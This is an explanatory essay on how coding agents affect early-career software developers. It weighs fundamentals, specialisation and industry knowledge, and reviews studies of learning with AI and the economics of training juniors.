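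Some evidence suggests that supervising AI is demanding. Developers in the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected often interrupted their agents and threw away much of the code, and the GitHub data on releases suggest that human checking and decision-making limit what gets finished. Westby and colleagues cite a field study in which AI tools slowed experienced developers on complex work. Those tools were older, but the result shows that knowing how to program doesn't automatically make someone good at working with AI.

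None of this shows that graduates can learn to supervise well enough to be hired for it. Tracy Camp of the Computing Research Association told Hollingsworth and Forster that the industry wants people who can oversee AI tools without blindly accepting their output, and that these skills are more common in experienced workers. Employers may well pay for good supervision and still prefer to hire someone with eight years' experience to do it. Willison, who works with agents constantly, says they help with deciding and checking too, but that his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problems and solutions. A graduate can practise interrupting an agent in a few weeks, but knowing when to interrupt requires knowing enough about software to see that the agent's plan is wrong.

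## The case for fundamentals and deeper specialisation

Recognising that an agent's plan is wrong can take different kinds of knowledge, and the Phoenix bug requires several. A developer with good fundamentals knows that a time zone is a set of rules about when clocks change, so a single "Mountain Time" option can't be right for both Denver and Phoenix. A database specialist knows how to correct thousands of stored appointments while the clinics keep booking. Someone who has worked in a clinic knows that receptionists tend to work around faulty software without telling anyone.

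Fundamentals are the general knowledge behind programming, such as algorithms, operating systems, networks and debugging. A technical speciality is deep knowledge of one field, such as security, databases or embedded systems (the software inside devices like pacemakers and car brakes). Industry knowledge means understanding how a business like banking or health care works, and it helps a graduate most when combined with programming. People who tell students to "go deep" may mean any of these, but the arguments and evidence for each differ.

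### Why depth might keep its value

The argument for fundamentals is that agents make mistakes that matter, that a person has to find them, and that finding them takes roughly the knowledge needed to write the code. The first claim is well supported, since developers in the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected deleted about 30% of what agents wrote. Most companies still want a person to check, though agents already do some of the reviewing and could do more.

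The last step is the weakest. A receptionist who has never programmed can see that a reminder is an hour out. But if two patients book the last free slot at the same instant, the program may accept both, and the fault could go undetected in testing for months. This is called a race condition, and in *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) includes it among the errors he thinks an expert still has to look for in AI-written code. He advises beginners to put data structures, algorithms, complexity and memory management first.

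The usual argument is that a speciality keeps its value because few people have it and it takes years to learn, so employers can't easily find a substitute. This holds only while employers need the speciality. It also assumes that AI can't easily supply knowledge that few people have, and that is much less certain.

The argument for industry knowledge is that clients pay for someone to take responsibility for the result, and nobody can do that for a payroll system without understanding payroll. Narayanan and Kapoor expect clients to keep paying for this. Graduates may struggle to get such work because clients give this kind of responsibility to people with a track record.

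A more modest case for specialisation suits beginners better. People who know the business ask better questions and give an AI agent clearer instructions. Employers made this point at four roundtables in November 2025, described in the Burning Glass Institute's *Redesigning Early-Career Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026). A senior banking executive called domain knowledge "a key differentiator for entry-level talent", and a managing director at a financial firm thought a debate class might be more useful than C++. Employers disagreed about whether technical depth or industry knowledge matters more in a beginner. These are the opinions of a small group, and NPower, the institute's partner in the work, trains people for technology jobs. The employers were also describing what they would like, and may not have hired accordingly.

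### What automation leaves for people to do

A school crossing guard in the United States earns a median of $36,370 a year and an air traffic controller $137,380, although both work to prevent collisions. Autor and Thompson (2024) opened a lecture with this comparison in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*. Almost any adult could learn the guard's job in a day or two, but very few could do the controller's.

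Autor and Thompson (2025) build a model on this idea in *Expertise*. They assume that expertise comes in levels, and that a person who can do a task at one level can also do every task below it. They also assume that each worker has to do all the tasks in a job that machines haven't taken over, because they are awkward to split between people. For instance, professionals still file their own travel receipts, since only the traveller knows what the money was for.

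Suppose a warehouse job consists of counting boxes, which all 100 job-seekers can do, and calculating prices, which only 30 can do, so 30 people qualify. If a scanner takes over calculating the prices, all 100 qualify, and pay gradually falls towards the rate for counting boxes.

If software takes over the counting instead, pay should rise, because every hour of the job now uses the scarcer skill. The same 30 people still qualify on paper, but someone who counted quickly and was only passable at prices would now struggle, and an employer could no longer take on a beginner to count boxes while learning the rest.

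Something like both cases happened in American workplaces between 1980 and 2018, when computers took over routine tasks from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the harder problem solving. The tasks inventory clerks lost included their most expert ones, such as working out prices, which left them mostly counting and stocking. Pay in the table is per hour, adjusted for inflation.

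| Job | What computers took over | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting clerks | Mostly simple tasks | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−32%) |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly expert tasks | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) | 0.54 million | 1.48 million (+175%) |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, using official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as expert if its description used uncommon words specific to a field, such as plumbing or engineering. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18% and its employment tended to fall. Occupations that needed more expertise also paid more even after adjusting for workers' education, which suggests that deep expertise may have value beyond the degree.

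Rare vocabulary is a rough guide to difficulty, since some trades just use more jargon. Autor and Thompson also accept that the accounting figures have another plausible explanation. Each clerk may have become so productive that employers ran out of accounts to keep. In that case, the jobs disappeared for lack of demand, and learning the harder work would have saved fewer people than the model implies.

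Autor and Thompson (2026) later applied the idea to programmers in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They argue that coding tools take over the easy part of a senior engineer's work, such as routine debugging, so seniors' pay should rise. But the tools also take over basic coding, which was the most expert part of a junior's work. They therefore predict lower entry-level pay and possibly more people entering the field, including some who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

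The US figures so far fit only half of this. Advertised pay has risen for senior developers, but it has also risen for beginners, by about 20% since early 2022, while firms employ fewer young developers. Accounting clerks also saw their pay rise and their jobs decline. The model works better if junior and senior developers count as one occupation that has lost its simple tasks, such as routine bug fixes. On that reading, graduates get hired by being able to do some of the remaining work, which is probably the best theoretical argument for depth.

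Autor and Thompson's prediction may still come true. It describes where the market would settle once people with little training had time to enter it, which could take years. The rise in advertised pay also doesn't account for applicants who got no offer.

### How long technical knowledge lasts

Specialised skills take years to acquire, so it matters how soon they go out of date. Deming and Noray (2020) studied this in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, using almost 23 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been either absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007.

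In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with 29% across all jobs. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Adobe Flash, once the usual way to animate web pages, was one of these obsolete skills, while Python was among the fastest-growing software skills.

Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. A worker's earnings in year t are

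w × [H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is what the career pays for each unit of skill, H is the skill a graduate brings from college, a is how much the worker learns each year, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year and that the worker has to learn from scratch.

Suppose two graduates both start with H = 60 and learn 6 units a year. One goes into computing, where w is 1.45 and Δ is 3%. The other chooses a slower-changing career, where w is 1 and Δ is 2%. In their first year they earn $87,000 and $60,000, so the computing graduate is 45% ahead. By their eleventh year they earn about $128,000 and $98,000, and the lead has shrunk by nearly a third, to 31%, because Δ is one percentage point higher in computing.

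The actual decline was slower than in this example. Deming and Noray's published analysis of census survey data from 2009 to 2017 found that graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than graduates in other subjects early in their careers and 33% more by age 50. An earlier version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, estimated that the premium for applied STEM degrees fell by more than half within ten years. The published figures are the better ones to quote for the degree itself.

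Graduates in other subjects who worked in computing and engineering jobs started with an earnings advantage of nearly 40%, which fell to 20% within a decade. The advantage of computer science and engineering graduates who worked outside those fields grew with age. The decline therefore seems to be tied more to the jobs than to the degree, though people who choose these majors may also differ in ability from those who don't.

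Deming and Noray's findings favour fundamentals over narrow tools, but only by inference. Much of the change in skill requirements came from particular software products, and a developer who understands memory or networks can apply that understanding to whichever product comes next. However, Deming and Noray compare whole majors, and they count computer science as a career-oriented subject whose skills go out of date. They did not measure how much theory each student had learned, so they can't show that students who learned more of it did better.

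Deming and Noray cite a study of what happened after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash. Demand for the skill collapsed, but programmers' wages held up because they quickly learned other things. That suggests their underlying knowledge carried over, which supports the case for learning fundamentals. It also means that choosing the wrong first tool need not ruin a career, at least when employers are hiring.

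Applying these results to 2026 raises a harder problem. In Deming and Noray's account, rapid change favours the young, who leave college with the newest skills while older workers have to relearn. Young STEM workers did earn relatively well during the computer revolution of the 1980s. Skill requirements are now changing even faster. According to CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, the share of tech job postings that mention an AI skill rose from 15% in January 2024 to 73% in May 2026. Yet beginners have lost ground. Perhaps coding agents devalue what graduates have just learned, whereas earlier technologies mostly devalued what older workers had learned years before.

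Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, find that new kinds of work create new expertise, which earns a premium. The premium depends on scarcity, so it presumably shrinks as more people learn the work. Students can't know which new fields will appear, but broad fundamentals at least help them learn one faster.

### Computing skills outside software

Some graduates will use computing in jobs outside software development. The joint study by Girls Who Code and the Burning Glass Institute concludes that foundational computer science skills have become more relevant in a range of industries. The researchers analysed job postings, traced the careers of women who had studied computer science, and held focus groups with women in technical jobs.

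The Burning Glass Institute's *Data Science is for Everyone* (2024) reported that 22% of US job postings in 2023 asked for at least one data skill, a category broad enough that it probably includes plenty of spreadsheet work. The spread of these skills predates generative AI. Security Magazine's *Employers Increasingly Demand Computer Science Skills in Non-Tech Jobs* (2018) described an analysis of more than 100 million postings from 2014 to 2016, which found that roughly two-thirds of the best-paid and fastest-growing jobs in fields such as design and marketing already called for computer science skills.

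A job posting that asks for a computing skill doesn't necessarily favour a computer science graduate. A marketing department may well prefer a marketing graduate who has learned some SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The computing skills that transfer most easily between fields are also the ones AI does best. The Burning Glass Institute, working with NPower, scored more than 500 skills from postings for 52 tech job titles and found data analysts among the most exposed to automation. The institute warns that certificates in SQL or Python now show minimum competence rather than specialisation.

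Beginners may find these jobs no easier to get. Shrinidhi Rao of the Burning Glass Institute, who worked on the Girls Who Code study, told Lichtenberg that more and more people will need the quantitative skills a computer science education teaches. But she said entry-level openings had narrowed in the same way for paralegals, marketing assistants and data scientists.

The best evidence on pay is Deming and Noray's finding that the pay advantage of computer science and engineering graduates outside technical jobs grew as they aged. Some of the ablest people seem to leave technical work deliberately. At 24, workers who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to be in a STEM job, but by 40 they were no more likely to be in one. However, these people mostly chose their jobs in a better market, and the older data don't show that pay will rise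 in the same way for a graduate who takes a supermarket job after 300 rejections.

CIO Dive reports that tech postings in finance and banking grew by 47% in a year, compared with 23% for tech postings overall. This also supports the case for industry knowledge, since banks have good reason to want programmers who understand lending or payments. But many of those openings probably ask for years of experience.

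### Where specialising can go wrong

Much specialist knowledge is codified, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI is strongest in this kind of knowledge. Security researchers publish the flaws they find, database companies publish long manuals, and chip makers publish data sheets for the parts that embedded programmers use. Few people read all these documents, so few job applicants have the knowledge in them, but a model trained on them can supply it.

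Tacit knowledge isn't safe from AI either. Autor and Thompson point out that modern AI learns from examples, so it can pick up rules that nobody has written down. An agent might detect even the receptionists' habit in Arizona by comparing booked times with arrival times and finding that patients turned up an hour "late" without anybody complaining, though it would need access to those records and a reason to compare them. Industry knowledge is probably best protected when companies never record it or won't share it, but graduates don't have that knowledge either until somebody hires them.

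AI also now works at expert level in several technical fields and has settled mathematical problems that had defeated specialists for decades, so rankings of safe specialities go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the Burning Glass Institute listed cybersecurity analysts among the tech roles least exposed to automation. AI has advanced quickly in security since then, and there was already reason to doubt the ranking. At one of the institute's own roundtables, a cybersecurity executive had said of the steps by which beginners used to advance, "All the easy things that would have helped are gone". The list also includes installers and field service technicians. Those jobs may be sound choices, but most computer science students are not aiming for them.

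Osmani describes two scenarios for specialists and generalists. In one, AI can do most of the work of developers who know a single product or framework, or the industry has moved on from that technology. For example, AI might take over 90% of the job of a specialist who only tunes SQL queries. In the other, "T-shaped" developers do well because they have deep expertise in one or two areas and a working knowledge of many others. He argues that AI helps them most because a developer who knows servers well can use it to build a decent user interface, while a narrow specialist has no other areas to expand into.

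Narrow specialists lose in both scenarios, so the two are less opposed than they look. Osmani does not consider that a narrow field could stay small, difficult and well paid. He lists COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, among the fields that stranded their experts, yet banks and government agencies still run old COBOL systems and need people to maintain them. He says his scenarios are meant to help people prepare, not to predict what will happen. He also says that nearly 45% of engineering roles now expect skill in more than one area. If that figure is right, it would count against the narrowest specialists.

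Becoming T-shaped requires a student to choose an area to learn deeply, and an early choice can easily turn out wrong. Osmani notes that employers wanted cloud specialists a few years ago and now want AI engineers. A first-year student who follows today's shortage will graduate in about 2030, along with others who made the same choice. A student loses less by choosing late, because fundamentals are useful in nearly every speciality and the student can learn them before choosing one.

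Even a well-chosen specialism may not lead to a first job, because employers seldom hire beginners as specialists. At the companies in the Copilot study, hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers held up, and new senior engineers were more likely to have a higher degree. That is mildly encouraging for graduates who specialise, but those senior hires already had experience. At the Burning Glass roundtables, employers who were unsure how AI would change their teams were turning to experienced hires and contractors. A graduate who studied security for two years is therefore competing with people who have ten years' experience defending company networks.

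Industry knowledge may be the exception, because people can acquire it without being programmers first. The Burning Glass Institute recommends that employers find a way to credit applicants' other work and life experience. A 35-year-old nurse who retrains as a developer knows things about hospitals that a new graduate can't learn from a course, and would be a plausible hire for a company that makes hospital software. A 21-year-old can gain a little of this knowledge from a part-time job on a clinic's front desk, though few recruiters would notice it on a software CV.

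## Whether beginners who work with AI still learn, and who pays to train them

Advocates of AI fluency usually assume that graduates can start by supervising agents and pick up deeper knowledge as they go, but advocates of depth doubt that they will pick it up. Suppose a junior developer gets the Phoenix bug today and gives it to an agent. The agent may well produce a correct fix in minutes, and the junior can send it for review without learning why Phoenix and Denver keep different time. Another junior might ask the agent to explain the fault before changing anything. The clinics get the same fix either way, and a manager would struggle to tell the two juniors apart that week.

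To find out whether beginners who work with AI still learn, researchers can take the AI away and test what each person knows. Several did this in 2026, mostly with programmers or computing students.

### Learning a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

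The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% gap. The difference is large for such a short exercise and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Screen recordings suggest this is because participants without AI ran into more errors, a median of three against one for participants with AI. Some of these errors make sense only to someone who understands how Trio schedules its work, so participants had to learn that to fix them. Anyone who supervises coding agents needs to be good at this kind of debugging.

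Shen and Tamkin then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
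| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug or check their work again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The average score with AI across these groups is about 51%, which implies an average of roughly 66% without it. So the seven people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, and took about as long. The two people who scored 86% may have learned more, but two people are too few to be sure.

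The participants also chose their own methods, and stronger programmers may simply prefer to ask about concepts. The bottom row of the table should worry new graduates. Although checking everything with AI looks conscientious, the four people who did so were the slowest and learned the least.

Participants worked with one library for about an hour, and only four of the 52 had coded for less than four years, so the study is better evidence about working programmers learning a new tool than about beginners. Shen did the work as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin is a researcher, though the finding does not favour the company's coding tools.

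### Students with a coding agent

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than chat assistants, because a person using an agent has less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students at two US colleges to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a larger board. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

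The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as what a function was for or what would change if someone altered a line. Finally, everyone had to add features to their game without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent users had better code to start from, which roughly made up for understanding it less. Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse after adjusting for the quality of that starting code.

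With the agent, students who had scored badly on a background quiz handed in games as good as those of students who had scored well, so a lecturer or recruiter who saw only the finished games could not have told the two groups apart.

Some habits were associated with better understanding. Students who put their requests in technical terms, naming the element or function they wanted changed, averaged 74% on the questions, against 65% for those who pasted in the task's requirements. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78%, against 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The students who went file by file also knew more to begin with, so the habit can't explain the whole difference. Even they scored below the average for students who had written their own code, which weakens the case that beginners will learn to program by reviewing what agents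 write.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, ran a similar test on novices at the University of New South Wales. The 55 students had 30 minutes to do three exercises in C, using either ChatGPT-4.5 or Google search with its AI features switched off.

| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
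| Same quiz two days later | 39% | 52% |
| Could recall a line of their own code accurately, straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Minutes spent | 16 | 24 |

Neither group forgot faster. The ChatGPT users had taken in less to start with, possibly because they spent a third less time on the exercises. Part of the quiz covered details of the particular programs, which a student can forget and still be a good programmer. Bergh and Vassar mention an earlier experiment with beginners in Python that found no significant difference in what students retained a week later. So there is a fairly strong case that AI weakens memory of a particular piece of code, but a weaker one that it leaves students worse at programming.

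### Trying to finish and trying to learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates learned more when they could use AI. In the experiment, 211 students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, mostly ChatGPT with GPT-4o. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

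Reading about gene editing is not much like programming, which may fully explain the different results, but the people in these experiments also had different aims. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could. Balepur and colleagues didn't tell participants that they would be asked about the code. The Sydney students with ChatGPT stopped early. Contractor and Reyes told their students to learn the subject, gave both groups the same time and paid them partly on results. The students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching.

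AI may help people who put the time it saves into learning and hurt people who just want to finish a task. None of these studies tested this by varying the instructions. If this is right, a junior developer with a list of bugs to fix by Friday is in much the same position as Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

How people used AI mattered in the essay study too. Most of those who used it mainly asked for explanations, and they did better than the group without AI in both sessions. About 9% had it write for them. Their essays were better than those of the group without AI in the first session, but not a week later, when they wrote without AI. These were probably fewer than ten students, so the result adds only a little to the pattern in the programming studies.

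*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised trials that used school-level fraction problems. In one trial, 349 people had GPT-5 available in a sidebar and 318 people solved the same problems without it. When the AI was removed for the last three problems, the first group did worse than the second and gave up more readily. Most of them had presumably studied fractions before, so this looks more like a loss of patience than of knowledge.

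### Classroom trials of AI tutors

Teachers can configure AI to withhold the answer, and trials of such tutors in programming courses have had modest results. In *Knowledge Markers* (2026), students worked with no AI, a tutor that gives advice but not solutions, or an ordinary chatbot. Both AI groups scored better on the exercises and felt less frustrated, but their learning gains were no higher. In *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026), students at TU Delft in the Netherlands and the University of Toronto saw AI-generated, step-by-step walk-throughs of how a program runs. The walk-throughs helped immediately in Delft, mainly with one topic, but not in Toronto. They made no difference to exam results at either university.

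The design of an AI tutor seems to matter. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial with 54 people, compared a plain chatbot with a tutor that withheld complete solutions and let learners write, run and fix code in the same place. Learners who used the tutor improved more, whether they started weak or strong. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either tool worked better than ordinary practice.

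Students can also learn to ask AI better questions. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that a short lesson on this, in a required introductory course at a large North American university, got students to write prompts aimed more at learning. That is encouraging because the lesson is cheap, and a firm could teach it to new staff in an afternoon.

All of these trials are short compared with the years it takes to become a senior developer. Longer records exist but are hard to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with heavier use of AI, but can't establish that AI is the cause.

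### Working faster is a separate question

The best-known evidence that AI helps beginners measures how much they produce. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The companies gave randomly selected developers access to GitHub Copilot before the rest. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week. The plausible range is wide, from about 6% to 46%, and results varied between the companies.

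Recent hires and junior developers raised their output by 27% to 39%, and senior developers by 8% to 13%, according to MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers. Juniors were also more likely to start using Copilot and to keep using it. The experiments date from 2022 and 2023, when Copilot used GPT-3.5, InfoQ (2024) reported, so the results come from an autocomplete tool that is now several generations old.

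The experiments counted completed tasks but didn't test what the juniors knew at the end. A junior who finishes a third more tasks could be getting a third more practice, or could only be getting better at accepting the AI's suggestions. The Sydney students got better marks for their code but remembered less of it, and the same could happen at work without showing up in a weekly task count. Higher output may not protect beginners' jobs either. In Raymond and Dillon's study of a different set of companies, hiring of junior software engineers fell after the contract reviews that led some of them to buy Copilot.

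METR's 2025 trial seems to contradict all this. Between February and June, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers had years of knowledge of the code that the AI lacked, so they had little to gain from using it and spent time checking its work.

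The follow-up began in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR now estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial (range 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (range 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI. Those developers are probably the ones who gain most from AI, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger.

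METR also points out that many developers run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a poor measure. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but doesn't trust its own data on how much. Agents have improved a good deal since the 2025 slowdown, which is now mainly of historical interest. The Copilot experiments suggested that AI narrows the gap between juniors and seniors, but if seniors now save time too, beginners have probably lost some of that advantage.

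### What juniors and seniors say about it

Two 2026 studies that asked people directly show how learning fits into a working week, which the experiments leave out. Both record the perceptions of small groups that the researchers found partly through people they knew, so neither can show how much anyone's learning has changed or how common an experience is.

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Their main principle was to use AI where they could check the result. They gave it tests, page layouts and simple database operations, and kept business rules and design decisions for themselves. One participant went against this principle and let AI write a business rule in a financial project without understanding it. The client noticed the resulting error, and the team had to reverse the transactions.

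This makes beginners look more sensible than the experiments would suggest. A junior who does the unfamiliar parts by hand still practises the parts that teach something. But three of the 13 worked in teams that already set deadlines on the assumption that people use AI, which leaves less time to work by hand. Most of the 13 said their learning had become shallower. One said that what they learn from AI is "much more forgettable" than what they learn by making a mistake and looking for the answer.

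The juniors' conversations with senior colleagues had also changed. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked seniors how to write something, because they got that from AI. Instead, they asked whether what they had written fitted the company's rules or the system's design. These conversations are better and take less of the senior's time. But they lack the basic questions that used to show seniors what a junior hadn't understood, and Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may now have to look for those gaps.

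Nearly everyone agreed that AI makes people dependent, and nearly everyone said it hadn't happened to them.

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), Yu and Moon interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started work. One senior, a start-up founder, had let many of his junior engineers go in late 2025 and said it made no difference to output. He could think of nothing a junior does better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won, about $70. He had started out as a part-time student developer, debugging and testing whatever came back. He worried about where the next seniors would come from but didn't think his company could do anything about it.

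By contrast, a senior at a large electronics firm said that juniors there still did much the same work as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes at big companies may protect beginners' work in a way that start-ups don't. This is plausible but rests on very few interviews.

One of the students wanted to do his assignments unaided but gave up because classmates who used ChatGPT were getting nearly perfect marks. He received the same grade in two related courses but felt he had learned far more in one of them, a difference his transcript would not show an employer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes a similar mismatch in student records, where marks for assignments done with AI available are well above marks in supervised exams without it. Exams and assignments differ in other ways too, so AI may not be the reason.

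### Why a firm might stop training

If beginners learn less on their own, teaching them matters more, and it takes senior developers' time. Juniors have traditionally paid for that time indirectly, through an arrangement that Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo describe in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). A novice wants an expert's knowledge but has no money to buy it, and can't make a binding promise to stay after learning it, because nobody can take knowledge back. So the expert teaches a little at a time, and in return the novice does routine work for less than it is worth.

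When AI does the routine work, novices have less to offer in exchange for training. But when it makes experts more productive, expertise is worth more, so novices will accept worse terms for longer to gain it. Training survives if the second effect outweighs the first. The model therefore doesn't predict the end of junior jobs, and a rise in seniors' pay, like the one in advertised salaries since 2022, could help save them.

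In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Enrique Ide models how young workers pick up tacit skills by doing entry-level tasks beside experienced workers. Automating those tasks raises output immediately, but fewer young people acquire the skills, and they have less to teach the next generation. Ide roughly estimates that this could lower long-run US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, which would leave the economy about 1.5% to 10% smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. In the same model, AI assistants can help people who missed out on training, but knowing that help is available gives juniors less reason to learn.

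A made-up example shows how AI could give firms less reason to train juniors. A software firm can train one junior developer a year, at a cost of $80,000 in pay and $30,000 in senior colleagues' time. Before AI, the junior's routine work was worth $100,000, so the net cost of training was $10,000. Now AI does much of that work, the junior's contribution is worth $60,000, and the net cost is $50,000.

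A newly trained senior earns an employer $80,000 more than the employer pays out. Half of the trainees stay with the firm that trained them and the other half move to one of the other nine firms, so a firm can expect to get back $40,000 per trainee. That more than covered the cost of training when it was $10,000, but it doesn't cover $50,000. The table shows a firm's yearly gain or loss now, including what it earns from seniors whom other firms trained.

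| | The other nine firms train | The other nine firms don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm trains | +$30,000 | −$10,000 |
| This firm doesn't | +$40,000 | $0 |

Each firm is $10,000 better off not training, whatever the others do. When all ten stop for this reason, each gains nothing, although each would have gained $30,000 if all had kept training.

If ten of the 100 seniors also retire or leave the trade every year, 50 are left after five years without new ones. A firm that is short of seniors can then hire one only from another firm in the same position. In practice, training takes several years, so juniors already in training would hide the shortage at first.

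The example leaves out some factors that would encourage training. When senior staff are scarce, their pay rises, which should persuade more graduates to accept low pay for a chance to reach that level, as Garicano and Rayo's model implies. Large firms that keep most of their staff also have more reason to train beginners than small firms do.

It also assumes that firms will still need human seniors. Agents are improving so fast that a manager might reasonably bet on them doing much of a senior's work before the shortage arrives. If the bet is wrong, firms can't train experienced developers quickly, and the managers who made it may have left.

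### What would make training pay again

In the example, training becomes worthwhile once it costs the firm less than the firm expects to get back, and several changes would make that happen.

| Change | Cost of training one junior | What the firm expects back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| AI halves the senior time a junior needs | $35,000 | $40,000 |
| The junior accepts $65,000 | $35,000 | $40,000 |
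| Somebody else pays $15,000 of the cost | $35,000 | $40,000 |
| Seven in ten trainees stay | $50,000 | $56,000 |

AI may already be reducing the time seniors spend training juniors. The Brazilian juniors took most of their how-to questions to AI, so their seniors presumably spent less time answering them. The firm still has to find out what a junior hasn't understood, and the classroom trials give little reason to think that an AI tutor can do all the teaching. But AI could make a junior cheaper to employ even if it teaches no better than a senior colleague.

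The textbook answer is that beginners pay for their training by accepting lower starting wages. There is little sign of this in software, where advertised pay for beginners has risen since 2022. Graduates with loans and rent to pay can accept only a limited cut, and firms may not want to be known for paying badly.

Some large firms say they are hiring more beginners. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said in February 2026 that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that people expect AI to do. IBM had first rewritten the jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. LaMoreaux argued that a company that stops hiring beginners will later have to hire experienced people from competitors at a higher cost, as in the last stage of the ten-firm example.

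IBM didn't say how many people it was starting from, so tripling that number may not add many jobs. It had also announced job cuts three months earlier. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare said in September 2025 that it aimed to take on 1,111 interns in 2026. Both announcements are plans, and the falling share of developer postings open to beginners suggests that most employers haven't followed. Both companies are big enough to promote from within, so they can expect to keep more of the benefit of training beginners.

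Firms can also redesign the work so that juniors still learn from it. A senior engineer at a mid-sized Korean company told Yu and Moon that newcomers to her team start by finding something tiny, such as a missing full stop in a live product, then correct it and take the change through review and release. They then get larger tasks without instructions on how to solve them, and eventually the team just asks them to find a problem and fix it. An agent could correct the full stop in seconds, but the company gives the job to newcomers so that they see how a change reaches customers. It is therefore paying for training openly instead of hiding the cost in routine work.

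Yu and Moon compare this with aviation and nuclear power. The US aviation regulator has urged airlines since 2013 to keep giving pilots chances to fly by hand, and nuclear plant operators have to requalify regularly, partly on simulators. Regulators push for this practice because losing the skill could harm passengers and people living near the plants. Most software firms have no such regulator, and few of their customers ask how the developers learned their skills.

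Paid placements spread the cost of training differently. At Northeastern University in Boston and the University of Waterloo in Canada, computing students alternate terms of study with months of paid work. An employer commits to a few months' pay instead of a permanent salary, and sees how a student works before deciding whether to hire them. Georgia Tech goes further by doing some of the training before its students start internships at AT&T. A placement can't replace several years of code review, but it gives a firm some evidence of what a student can do.

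A levy deals most directly with firms that leave training to others. The UK charges large employers 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million and lets them spend the money on apprenticeships, so a firm that trains nobody still pays. But employers can also spend it on training existing staff, and many have, which does not help people looking for a first job.

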